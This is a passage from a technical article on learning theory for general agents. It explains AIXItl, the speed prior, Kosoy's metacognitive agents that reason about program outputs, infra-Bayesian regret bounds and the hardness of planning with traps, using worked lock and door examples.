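*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also describes a limit-computable agent that explores more than AIXI. It is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means its expected future reward approaches, on average over time, the best still possible from its current situation. An agent that has locked itself in the bad room meets this standard, because nothing better is possible from there.

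### AIXItl

Limit computability puts no bound on how long the agent has to calculate, but in Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, the designer sets a maximum program length of $l$ bits and a maximum running time of $t$ steps per cycle. These programs are candidate policies rather than candidate environments. In each cycle, each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain.

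AIXItl follows the program with the highest reward estimate, so it has to exclude programs that overestimate. Before the first cycle, it searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward under AIXI's prior. It runs all of these programs in every cycle and stops any that exceeds $t$ steps.

Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, by this measure, as every policy that stays within the limits and has such a proof. But it may need about $t\cdot 2^{l}$ steps per cycle. If $l$ is 100, enough for about a dozen characters of text, and $t$ is 1,000, that is about $10^{33}$ steps. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would take 40 million years to choose one action. The time needed for the initial search also grows exponentially with the permitted proof length.

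AIXItl still allocates its computing time in advance. In every cycle, each remaining program may use up to $t$ steps, regardless of how badly it has done so far or how little depends on the next action.

### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior is defined by a procedure that runs all programs in phases, with no fixed time limit. In phase $i$, each program of length $\ell \le i$ bits gets $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. A program's time therefore doubles with each phase, and each additional bit of length halves it. For example, in phase 20, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and an 11-bit program gets 512.

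Phase $i$ counts with a weight of $2^{-i}$, and a program that produces the observed data in that phase counts with the usual $2^{-\ell}$. If the program needs $T$ steps, it first succeeds around phase $\ell+\log_2 T$. Its total weight is therefore roughly proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-2\ell}}{T}$$

If two programs have the same length and produce the same data, but one takes a thousand times as long to run, it gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

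The procedure is computable but slow. It takes about $2^{\ell}\,T$ steps in total to complete an $\ell$-bit program that needs $T$ steps, because it divides its steps among all the programs. For a 100-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the total is about $10^{33}$, the same as before. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that restrictions of this kind typically lead to agents that are computable but still intractable.

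There is also reason to doubt that a shortcut exists. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions recent research on finding the length of the shortest program that outputs given data within a time limit. This research connects the difficulty of the problem to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography relies on the assumption that such functions exist. If they do, no efficient method solves the problem in general.

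The speed prior also fixes in advance how much time each program gets, based only on the program's length. It treats slow computation as evidence against a hypothesis, so it gives the lock's rule a low weight if the rule takes long to compute. But the manufacturer may have calculated all the digits years ago and stored them in a table, in which case the lock finds a digit just as quickly for a slow rule as for a fast one. A metacognitive agent can consider a rule probable and still decide that it would take too long to compute at the moment.

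### Fixed and chosen allocation

Kosoy objected that classical reinforcement learning allocates resources statically, in that a hypothesis is either in the prior or not. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent can usually approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour only if it can find a good policy for every hypothesis in its prior, which usually requires being able to simulate every hypothesis.

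A prior over all programs can describe almost anything, but the agent can't use it. Efficient algorithms exist for some other priors, such as those over environments with few states, but Kosoy points out that these priors usually have no preference for simple hypotheses and cannot describe the real world in any detail. She also suspects that time limits work badly because they are unrelated to how complex programs are built from simpler ones.

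In an invented example of the alternative, an agent has 1,000 steps of computing time per cycle and considers twenty rules for the lock, one of which is $f$. If it divides its time equally, each rule gets 50 steps. This is enough to compute $f$ for the number 6, which takes 8 steps, but not for 27, which takes 111. Considering $f$ therefore doesn't help the agent with most difficult numbers.

A metacognitive agent can begin the same way. If the first few numbers are easy and only $f$ gives the right digit for all of them, the agent can then spend all 1,000 steps on $f$, which is enough for every starting number below a billion.

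An ordinary learner programmed to stop running rules that have failed would do just as well in this example, but it would be following a procedure that its designer had fixed. The metacognitive agent can compare the reward it would lose by running a program with the value of the output. If the reward for the right digit were only 0.1 and the lock still deducted 0.2 for every cycle of waiting, pressing a random button would be better than running any program.

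However, the agent's core also needs computing time to decide which program to submit, and finding the best choice could take longer than running the program. If all twenty rules needed fewer than 50 steps, the agent could run them all and would gain nothing from choosing.

### A true hypothesis with unknown predictions

When every hypothesis must take little computation to simulate, limits on computing time also limit what the agent can believe. If an exact simulation of the world takes more steps than the agent has, its prior cannot include the true description, so the problem is not realizable.

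A metacognitive agent can hold the hypothesis that the world behaves as program $p$ without ever running $p$, and that hypothesis can be short and exactly true. In Kosoy's formalism, the environment $\mu_\gamma$ looks up the output of $p$ on the answer sheet $\gamma$ and returns it as the next observation. Describing this environment takes little more than the text of $p$, however long $p$ takes to run. The agent's uncertainty about the observation is then its uncertainty about one line of the answer sheet.

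Such a hypothesis can be useful even if the agent never finishes running the program. Suppose the lock shows numbers so large that every run of $f$ exceeds the time limit. The agent presses 4 for some number $k$ and happens to be right. If it is confident that the lock uses $f$, it can conclude that $f(k)=4$. The lock later shows $2k$. The agent knows that doubling a number adds one step, so it presses 5 and receives the reward.

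*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concludes from this that the agent can describe any computable world exactly, apart from its uncertainty about computations. The agent can even hold the hypothesis that the world is a random sample from a prior like AIXI's, which is the idea behind quoted priors.

Non-realizability shifts from the agent's beliefs about the world to its beliefs about computation, since the correct answer sheet $\gamma^*$ is uncomputable. This helps because the agent can test many mathematical claims on its own computer whenever it has time, and an incomplete hypothesis can leave the rest open. But a true description of the world in terms of a program is of little use if the agent knows nothing about that program's outputs.

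Kosoy restricts this conclusion to computable worlds, so it does not cover a world that contains an AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) approach the problem of other agents differently in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, using universal agents that also predict themselves.

AIXI's way of predicting can also partly succeed on sequences outside its class of hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a version of Solomonoff's predictor learns to predict the part of a sequence that follows a computable, deterministic rule, even when the whole sequence is uncomputable. For example, it could learn that every even-numbered bit is zero, even if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Kosoy lists extensions to random subsequences and to reinforcement learning as open problems.

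### Guarantees for equal resources

In 2019, Kosoy expected that an agent with a computer would have better guarantees than a classical learner with the same resources. She thought this would follow from general regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses, but no proof seems to have appeared since. In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still gave especially strong guarantees as a motivation for studying metacognitive agents, not as a result.

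Appel and Kosoy have proved general regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses, but a gap remains between the regret they guarantee and the regret they show to be unavoidable. The bounds concern how many rounds the agent needs to learn, not how much computation it needs, so they don't show which agent makes better use of the same computing time.

In her later notes, Kosoy describes what a guarantee for a metacognitive agent should look like. She compares three benchmarks, which we can apply to the lock. Suppose the true hypothesis is that the right digit is $f(k)$, with the outputs of $f$ left entirely open, and that the lock deducts 0.2 per cycle of waiting. The benchmarks are the rewards that the following policies can guarantee for each number:

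| Policy used as the benchmark | If a run takes one cycle | If no run finishes in time |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy without the computer | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The best policy with the computer | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| The best policy for someone who knows every output | 1 | 1 |

Kosoy proposes comparing the agent with the best policy that can use the computer. This policy can do better than guessing, but it has to run programs to find out what they output. She considers it too weak a standard to compare the agent with the best policy without the computer, since the agent could meet it by pressing buttons at random. If the agent had to match someone who knows every output, it would need to open the lock even when it can't finish running the program. She argues that this is typically infeasible and leads to agents like AIXI.

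The difference between 0.1 and 0.8 does not prove the 2019 claim, because only one of the two policies has a computer. A fair comparison would give the classical learner as much total computing time for its own calculations as the metacognitive agent uses, including the time the agent's core spends on learning and choosing programs.

One of AIXItl's candidate policies could be a complete metacognitive agent, including a simulation of its computer. If this policy stayed within AIXItl's length and time limits and had the required proof, AIXItl would do at least as well by Hutter's measure, but it might need $2^{l}$ times as much computation. Any advantage of the metacognitive agent must therefore lie in what it achieves with a given amount of computing time.

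### The computer as part of the environment

AIXI could learn how a computer behaves, as it could with any other part of its environment, but it would gain no mathematical knowledge from the computer.

The objection is stronger for agents with limited resources. An ordinary reinforcement learner could discover by trial and error that it earns rewards by typing in a certain program and pressing the digit that appears. In the Bayesian version, one can even rewrite the metacognitive agent as an ordinary one by averaging $\mu_\gamma$ over all answer sheets. This gives a single probability distribution over everything that passes through the two interfaces, which is all a Bayes-optimal agent needs to decide what to do.

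The metacognitive agent therefore differs from AIXI in its hypotheses. A learner that knows nothing about computers has to discover that running a program twice gives the same output, and that what it reads on the computer is related to what opens the lock. The metacognitive agent's prior already assumes that outputs are consistent and includes hypotheses that connect the lock to the computer, so the agent can learn which button to press from a single run.

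Kosoy concedes in her later notes that one could in principle restate guarantees for metacognitive agents as ordinary infra-Bayesian ones. But the hypotheses would then have such a peculiar form that guessing them seems impossible without starting from metacognitive agents.

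## Learning by computation before the situation arises

A metacognitive agent can use quiet periods to work on problems it has not yet met. Kosoy described this in another 2019 comment, taking up Demski's idea of thinking before acting. For example, an agent may have learned a rule from the world but be unable to apply it fast enough. By running programs on its computer, it may find a faster one that gives the same answers, which it can then use when the situation arises.

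### A slow program and a fast one

The shortest program for a task is often not the fastest. A very short program can test whether a twelve-digit number is prime by trying every divisor up to the number's square root, which takes up to a million divisions. Much faster tests exist, but they require more code.

In Kosoy's argument, $P_1$ is a short, slow program and $P_2$ is a long, fast one, and both give the same output on every input. The agent considers three hypotheses:

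- $H_1$: the environment follows $P_1$.
- $H_2$: the environment follows $P_2$.
- $M$: $P_1$ and $P_2$ always give the same output.

$H_1$ is simple, so the agent can learn it from few observations, but by the time $P_1$ has finished it may be too late to act. $H_2$ is easy to use, but it is complex, so the agent would need many observations to learn it directly. $M$ is also complex, but it is a mathematical hypothesis, so the agent can test it on its computer while nothing is happening outside. Once the agent has learned both $H_1$ and $M$, it can run $P_2$ and do as well as if it had learned $H_2$.

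Suppose a new model of the lock shows one number per hour. The agent must press a button before its computer has completed 10,000 further steps, and at the end of the hour the lock reveals the right digit, whatever the agent pressed. $P_1$ is 40 bits long and takes a million steps for each number, while $P_2$ is 400 bits long and takes a thousand. (All these figures are invented.)

An agent that has learned only $H_1$ completes just a hundredth of the calculation before the deadline, so it has to guess and earns 0.1 per round on average. If it has also learned $M$, it runs $P_2$, gets the digit with 9,000 steps to spare and earns 1. In infra-Bayesian terms, $H_1$ and $M$ are both incomplete hypotheses. Assuming both leaves fewer possibilities over which to take the worst case, which raises the reward the agent can guarantee from 0.1 to 1.

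### How many samples the agent needs

A standard bound from learning theory gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose the lock draws its numbers independently from a fixed distribution. The agent discards every hypothesis that has disagreed with a revealed digit, and adopts the one with the highest weight among those that remain. If the true hypothesis has weight $w$, then

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/w)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

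samples are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the adopted hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the numbers.

To see why, take a hypothesis that is wrong more often than this. It survives $n$ samples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}=\delta w$. The true hypothesis always survives, so the agent never adopts a hypothesis with weight below $w$. Each bad hypothesis it could adopt therefore survives with probability at most $\delta$ times its own weight. The weights add up to at most one, so the probability that any of these bad hypotheses survives is at most $\delta$.

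With AIXI's weights, a hypothesis of $\ell$ bits has $w=2^{-\ell}$. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.01, and the computer performs a million steps per second, the bound gives:

| Hypothesis | Bits | Samples | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H_1$ | 40 | about 3,200 rounds with the lock | 135 days |
| $H_2$ | 400 | about 28,200 rounds with the lock | 3.2 years |
| $M$ | 400 | about 28,200 runs of both programs | 8 hours |

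$M$ counts as 400 bits here because the agent already has $P_1$ and only needs to add $P_2$. Between rounds, the agent can collect a sample for $M$ by drawing a number from the same distribution as the lock, running both programs on it and comparing the outputs. With a probability of at least 98%, after about 135 days the agent can use $P_2$ to press the right digit at least 98% of the time. (The two error rates add up, and so do the two probabilities of failure.) An agent that considers only programs fast enough to meet the deadline has to learn $H_2$ from the lock, and the bound for that is more than three years.

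These numbers of samples are sufficient, but the agent may need far fewer. Each revealed digit carries at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information, so the agent needs at least about 120 digits to identify one of $2^{400}$ equally likely programs and about 12 to identify one of $2^{40}$. The true requirement could lie anywhere between these minimums and the sufficient numbers, but by either measure learning $H_2$ takes roughly ten times as many rounds as learning $H_1$.

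The advantage also depends on the agent losing little by spending idle time on tests. The 28,200 tests of $M$ take about 28 billion steps. If the lock showed a new number every 10,000 steps, with no gaps, the agent would complete the tests only after 2.8 million rounds. It would do much better to learn $H_2$ directly.

### Counting two kinds of samples

Kosoy suggested turning the argument into a requirement for good agents. Let $H$ be any physical hypothesis and $M$ any purely mathematical one. If both are true, the agent should learn their conjunction once it has enough physical samples for the complexity of $H$ and enough mathematical samples for the complexity of $M$. She counts the conjunction as learned when the agent obtains the reward that $H$ and $M$ together guarantee.

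She gave no formula. For the lock, one could require the agent to come within $2\varepsilon$ of that reward, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, as soon as

$$n_{\text{phys}}\ge\frac{\ln(1/w_H)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\quad\text{and}\quad n_{\text{math}}\ge\frac{\ln(1/w_M)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $w_H$ and $w_M$ are the weights of the two hypotheses.

Under an ordinary bound, "$H_1$ and $M$" is a single hypothesis of 440 bits, and the agent needs about 31,000 rounds with the lock, even more than for $H_2$. Kosoy's criterion keeps two separate counts. Under it, the agent needs only 3,200 rounds with the lock, because it can do the rest of its learning on its computer.

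Kosoy thought it plausible that one could state the criterion rigorously. Nobody appears to have proved that an agent can satisfy it in general.

### The cost of finding the fast program

The bound gives a number of samples that is enough to judge the candidates, but it doesn't limit how long it takes to find a good one. There are $2^{400}$ programs of 400 bits, or about $10^{120}$. A computer that rejected a billion billion of them every second would need about $10^{95}$ years to go through them all. Even the 40-bit programs are too many for the agent's computer, which would take 35,000 years to run them all for a million steps each on a single number. The agent therefore needs a way to find promising programs without trying them all, and so does an agent that learns $H_2$ from the lock.

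Sometimes finding a fast program is trivial. If the lock only shows numbers up to 1,000, the agent can run $P_1$ on all of them in 17 minutes and store the outputs in a table. A program that looks up the answer in this table is long and fast, and the agent knows it is correct.

A rigorous criterion would have to limit computing time as well as samples. Kosoy and Pathak point out that a regret bound that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ is too weak, because a learner can postpone a calculation that takes exponential time until it has collected exponentially many observations. Its running time is then polynomial in the amount of data, and its average regret still tends to zero. They rule this out by requiring the regret to be at most $T^{1-\alpha}$ times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed $\alpha>0$.

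### Agreement on samples is not equality

However many numbers the agent tests, two programs may still differ on one it has not tried. A program that differs from $P_1$ on one number in a million has a 97% chance of passing all 28,200 tests.

Fermat's test for prime numbers is a real example. It classifies an odd number $k$ as prime if dividing $2^{k-1}$ by $k$ leaves a remainder of 1. This takes only about forty multiplications for a twelve-digit number, and it is nearly always right. The smallest exception is 341, which passes the test although it equals 11 × 31. Only about a hundred thousand of the odd numbers up to a trillion are exceptions, so an agent that compared Fermat's test with trial division on 28,200 random numbers would probably find no difference.

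If the lock draws its numbers at random, such rare exceptions barely reduce the agent's expected reward. But a physical hypothesis can leave open which numbers the lock will show, and under the maximin rule the agent must then prepare for the worst case. A manufacturer who wanted to keep the agent out could show it 341 every time. Equality on 99% of random numbers is therefore not enough to guarantee any reward, though exact equality would guarantee the full reward. A proof of the criterion would need an assumption about how the agent's test inputs relate to those it will meet later, or evidence for $M$ other than agreement on samples.

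### When complexity is a poor guide

Kosoy's criterion ties the number of physical samples to the complexity of $H$. This works for the lock because the lock reveals the right digit after every round. In general, what the agent observes depends on what it does, and even a simple environment, like the terminal with a password, can take very long to learn.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses such terminals to rule out what would otherwise be a natural form of regret bound:

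$$\tilde O\!\left(K^{\alpha}\,\tau^{\beta}\,T^{\gamma}\right),\qquad \gamma<1$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest description of the environment, $\tau$ measures how long it can take to get from one state to another, and $T$ is the number of rounds. The symbol $\tilde O$ means we ignore constant and logarithmic factors. An agent needs about $2^n$ rounds to learn a password of $n$ bits, but the formula would give a learning time polynomial in $n$, because $K$ and $\tau$ are both roughly $n$.

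Kosoy's proposed remedy is to distinguish structured from random information. A password is random, and an agent can only find it by trial and error, whereas a law of nature has structure that it can pick up gradually. Algorithmic statistics has a measure of structure called sophistication. One describes the data as the output of a program on some input, with a total length close to the minimum, and makes the program as short as possible. The length of this program is the sophistication, and the input holds the random part. If $P$ is the sophistication of the environment and $R$ the number of random bits, she hopes for a bound of the form

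$$\tilde O\!\left(P^{\alpha}\,2^{\eta R}\,\tau^{\beta}\,T^{\gamma}\right)$$

with another constant $\eta$. Only the random bits would then make learning exponentially slow. This too is a proposal without a proof.

In a later comment, she similarly asked whether most of the facts an agent could learn in its idle time might be noise, even though there are always new ones to learn. If a single algorithm could work out every computation using a sequence of random bits, that algorithm would contain all the structure there is. She first thought that Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, provided such a sequence, because its digits are random in a precise sense but encode which programs halt. She later added that the method is only guaranteed to finish if it receives the correct digits. She left the question open for agents with limited resources.

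### Regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses

Proving Kosoy's criterion in the infra-Bayesian version would require regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses. Several such bounds exist, but none separates mathematical from physical samples.

The early results showed that agents can learn certain classes of incomplete hypotheses, but not how fast. Kosoy proved this for environments that have a finite number of states and no traps, because the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever nature does within the limits of the hypothesis.

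Kosoy's 2024 thesis added rates for bandits. Each hypothesis in it is a set of linear equations that the probabilities of the outcomes must satisfy, and her algorithm, IUCB, extends the optimistic rule of UCB to such hypotheses. Its regret after $T$ rounds is at most about

$$Z^2\left(\frac1s+1\right)C\sqrt{W\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $Z$ is the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses, and $W$ is the number of equations. The other two quantities have no counterpart in the classical theory. The bound gets worse as $s$ approaches zero, which happens when the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of probability distributions at a very shallow angle. $C$ measures how sensitive the problem is to small errors. The number of actions and outcomes does not appear, so both can be very large.

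Appel and Kosoy replaced $Z^2$ with $Z$, which matches the dependence on dimension in the classical bound for linear bandits. They derived this from a more general theory based on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for complete hypotheses. Suppose the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution it has chosen, and an opponent who knows that distribution picks the hypothesis under which the agent loses the most reward. The opponent may only pick hypotheses whose predictions for these actions are within $\varepsilon$ of the agent's beliefs. The coefficient is the agent's expected loss when it has chosen the best distribution. If the coefficient is small, the agent can always act so that any hypothesis under which it would lose much reward also predicts observations that differ noticeably from its beliefs.

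For incomplete hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy had to change the measure of distance. A hypothesis now counts as close if the agent's prediction is close to any of the distributions it allows. They also replaced the sharp cutoff at $\varepsilon$ with a gradual one. The regret is then at most

$$2T\cdot\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is the modified coefficient. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's predictions have a total squared error of at most $\beta$ and overestimate its total reward by at most $\alpha$.

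The predictions come from an algorithm that works like a betting market. Every hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds whenever the hypothesis rules them out. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept violating a true hypothesis, its bettor's wealth would grow until it exceeded all the money in the market, which is impossible. The market also needs a bettor who profits whenever the odds overestimate the reward, because a prediction can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, if a hypothesis states only that an action returns at least 0.7, and the action returns 0.8, a market that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis.

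With $N$ hypotheses, the total squared error is at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$. This bound has the same form as the sample bound for the lock because each bettor starts with a share of about $1/(2N)$. For $2^{400}$ hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 283, so the average squared error is at most 0.01 after about 28,300 rounds. However, the algorithm would have to keep an account for each of the $2^{400}$ bettors.

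Appel and Kosoy also applied the theory to reinforcement learning in episodes. The best earlier bound on regret grew as $T^{2/3}$ with the number of episodes $T$, and theirs grows as $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. Under the new bound, reducing the average regret to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many episodes, instead of a thousand. Their upper and lower bounds can still be far apart. If the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, for instance, the upper bound grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound only as $T^{1/2}$, ignoring estimation error.

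Among these, only Kosoy and Pathak have a positive result on computing time. In their special case, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The learner represents what it has learned so far with an ellipsoid and repeats the most promising action until the average outcome lies too far outside the ellipsoid. It then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The total regret is about $\sqrt T$. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker bound of $T^{2/3}$, and credit the improvement to the language model GPT-6 Astra, which worked from their notes.

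The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. This is a natural case, because the probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes form a simplex. Even an agent that knew the true hypothesis could not then efficiently find the best action, unless P = NP. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which finding the best action for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. They left open whether their techniques can make Appel and Kosoy's algorithms efficient.

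### How much the guarantees are worth

David Matolcsi studied infra-Bayesianism as a scholar in the MATS programme before Kosoy's thesis appeared. He concluded that the provable guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments were "pretty weak", although he thought the theory might bring the problem closer to a solution. He objected that an agent can have low regret under every hypothesis and still behave foolishly.

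In one of his examples, an agent presses button X or Y in each round and then observes a bit. Pressing X has no penalty, and pressing Y has a penalty of 1. If the bit is 1, the agent loses another 10. The buttons don't affect the bits, so the agent should always press X. Instead, it presses Y as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X for good once they deviate.

Suppose every hypothesis states only that the probability of a 1 lies in a certain interval in each round. The policy's regret then never exceeds about 2.2 under any of them, however long the agent runs. If the interval allows only a small probability of a 1, an alternating pattern soon breaks. If it allows a large probability, a sequence with as many ones as possible can cause more loss than an alternating one. But if the bits do alternate forever, the only true hypothesis is that the probability lies between 0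 and 1, and its benchmark is a loss of 10 per round. The agent easily meets this benchmark with an average loss of 6, although it could have lost only 5.

A richer class of hypotheses helps, and here Matolcsi found that incomplete hypotheses have an advantage over complete ones. Suppose the bit is 1 in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1), and 0 in all other rounds. No environment with finitely many states produces this sequence exactly, but a simple incomplete hypothesis is that the bit is 0 whenever the round number is divisible by 4 or 9. The worst case under this hypothesis is a loss of 6.67 per round. The square-free sequence causes a loss of about 6.08 per round, so an agent that also wasted 1 per round would lose about 7.08. Because this exceeds the worst case, an agent with low regret under the hypothesis can't keep wasting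 1 per round.

Matolcsi doubted that a class of hypotheses could be rich enough to exclude all such failures and still fit into an agent smaller than its environment. The later regret bounds are faster and more general, but they use the same benchmark, so the policy with the alternating bits would satisfy them too. The metacognitive agent can therefore guess forever at the lock with the short deadline and still have low regret under $H_1$ alone. It has to do better only once it has learned $M$ or $H_2$.

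Matolcsi also imagined an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. When several unexpectedly good things happen to the agent, none of its hypotheses explains them, and the regret bound no longer prevents it from touching the stove. Kosoy agreed that the bound permits this, but replied that a natural algorithm such as UCB would follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, and would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so. Her first proposal for a stronger requirement that would exclude the behaviour made no sense, she found, because two hypotheses can both be true without any policy being optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never be sure that doing so has no benefit elsewhere.

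## Using computed facts to plan when mistakes are irreversible

No policy has a good regret bound for the two doors that lock behind the agent, so one might ask only for a Bayes-optimal policy. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that traps make this policy too hard to compute, even if the agent knows its prior exactly. Kosoy proposes to address this with the quoted prior, which turns the search for a good plan into a question about the outputs of programs.

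### Why the best plan is hard to compute

Posterior sampling approaches Bayes-optimal behaviour efficiently if there are no traps and only a few small environments to consider. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It then updates on what it has seen and draws again. This is dangerous when there are traps, because the agent may draw a hypothesis under which a fatal action looks best. Suppose it is 70% sure that the good room is on the left, and has 100 rounds left. The Bayes-optimal policy takes the left door and has an expected reward of 70. Posterior sampling takes the right door three times in ten, which lowers the expected reward to 58.

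Kosoy asked theoretical computer scientists whether an efficient method exists for problems with traps. One respondent proved that planning is NP-hard even if all the hypotheses are deterministic. Unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm sometimes falls short of the best plan by at least a constant divided by the number of hypotheses.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A corridor has a series of junctions, and the agent turns left or right at each one. Three turns, each at a different junction, are exits, such as left at junction 2, right at junction 5 and right at junction 9. An exit leads to a room where the agent gets a reward of 1 in every later round. Any other turn leads to the next junction or, at the last junction, to a room with no reward and no way out. Each hypothesis specifies a different set of three exits, and the agent considers all the hypotheses equally likely.

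Along the way, the agent learns only that it hasn't found an exit yet, so it loses nothing by listing all its turns in advance. Its chance of success is the share of hypotheses under which the list leads to an exit. To find out whether some list works for all of them, the agent has to solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Each junction is a variable, left and right stand for true and false, and each hypothesis is a clause with three terms. With 100 junctions there are about $10^{30}$ lists, and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case.

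The room with no way out is essential. If the last junction led back to the start, the agent could turn left everywhere on its first pass and right everywhere on its second, and one of the two passes would find an exit whichever hypothesis was true.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the problem as hard even for "a small number of deterministic hypotheses", but it is hard only if that number grows with the size of the problem. With ten deterministic hypotheses, the agent's state of knowledge is the set of hypotheses its observations have ruled out, so there are only 1,024 possible states of knowledge. If the environment has 100 states, the agent can work backwards from the last round through about 100,000 combinations of state and knowledge. In the corridor, the number of hypotheses grows with the number of junctions, and 400 hypotheses give $2^{400}$ possible states of knowledge.

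*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves a closely related result about policies that can depend only on the current state and the round. Deciding whether a single such policy can reach a given average reward across a set of environments is NP-complete once episodes last three rounds, and approximating the best average is also hard.

Kosoy also wanted to know whether Bayes-optimal planning is harder than NP, because good approximations would then be less likely. It is no harder than NP when the hypotheses are deterministic and the number of rounds is limited. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a random draw among deterministic environments with hidden states amounts to a single environment of the same kind, for which planning is NP-complete. A proposed plan is easy to check because a deterministic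 policy can produce at most one history per hypothesis, so the plan only has to list the actions for those histories.

If the hypotheses involve chance, finding the exact optimum is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and most researchers believe it is much larger than NP. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) reports the hardness result for an agent that knows every candidate environment in full but not which one it is in. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) credits the proof to Steimle and colleagues.

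The difficulty is that the agent's beliefs change as it acts. Asmuth and Littman (2012) treat Bayes-optimal planning as planning in a larger environment whose states include those beliefs. This environment grows exponentially with the amount of history the agent retains. They use a search that samples possible futures, and show that under certain conditions it is nearly Bayes-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps. This guarantee still allows some bad steps, and at the two doors a single one is enough to ruin everything.

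Planning is easier if the agent can tell the candidate environments apart by what it observes while following the best policy. For this case, Rakhlin and co-authors (2024) found a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which is slower than a polynomial one but far faster than an exponential search. In the corridor, the agent cannot tell the environments apart this way, because the remaining hypotheses have all made the same predictions up to that point.

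### A prior in the form of a program

In the lock example, the agent held physical hypotheses directly, such as "the right digit is $f(k)$", and only their predictions depended on computations. Kosoy suggests it might be more interesting to put all beliefs about the world "inside quotation". In this version, the designer writes a program that samples possible worlds from a prior $\zeta$, and the agent believes this program describes its situation. The agent doesn't need to know what probabilities the program gives.

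Her example for $\zeta$ is the prior over all programs that AIXI uses. A sampler, which she calls $M$, can draw from this prior using an oracle that decides whether two lambda terms are equivalent. $M$ first generates a random program $p$ by tossing coins, so that each program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$. This program determines the world. Whenever the world has to produce an observation, $M$ goes through the possible observations, uses the oracle to check whether $p$ applied to the history so far is equivalent to each one, and returns the first that is.

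$M$ never has to run $p$, so it doesn't get stuck if $p$ runs forever. In that case, the oracle answers no every time and the world produces nothing more. Kosoy calls this prior unnormalized because the probabilities of the possible observations can add up to less than one.

No real agent has such an oracle, but $M can instead consult a point $\gamma$ in $\Gamma$, the space of answer sheets, because $\gamma$ also contains a yes or a no for every pair of lambda terms. $M$ then samples a world as it would be if $\gamma$ were correct. Kosoy writes $Z(\gamma)$ for the resulting distribution over worlds. The agent's overall belief, written $\Theta\ltimes Z$, combines $Z$ with $\Theta$, the agent's own distribution over answer sheets, by drawing $\gamma$ from $\Theta$ and then a world from $Z(\gamma)$.

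For AIXI's prior, with programs that leave nothing to chance, the probability of a history $h$ given the agent's actions is

$$\Pr(h)=\sum_{p}2^{-\ell(p)}\;\Theta\big(\{\gamma:\ \text{program } p \text{ produces } h \text{ according to } \gamma\}\big)$$

In AIXI's formula, the last factor is 1 if $p$ produces $h$ and 0 if it doesn't. Here it is the probability the agent assigns to $p$ producing $h$. As the agent learns more about what programs output, its factors move towards AIXI's.

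A much smaller example has only two worlds. The quoted prior is a program that runs another program, $q$, and returns world 1 if $q$ outputs 1 and world 2 if $q$ outputs 0. Someone who knew the output of $q$ would see no uncertainty in this prior, because it always returns the same world. But the agent hasn't run $q$, and it puts 70% of its weight on answer sheets on which $q$ outputs 1 and 30% on sheets on which $q$ outputs 0. When it replaces the oracle with its own belief, world 1 gets probability 0.7 and world 2 gets 0.3. Once it has run $q$, it puts all the weight on one world.

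### Running the program before choosing a door

Let the good room be on the left in world 1 and on the right in world 2. As before, the good room gives a reward of 1 per round, the other room gives nothing, and the agent has 100 rounds. The agent can stay outside for any number of rounds, but earns nothing there. Running $q$ takes two rounds.

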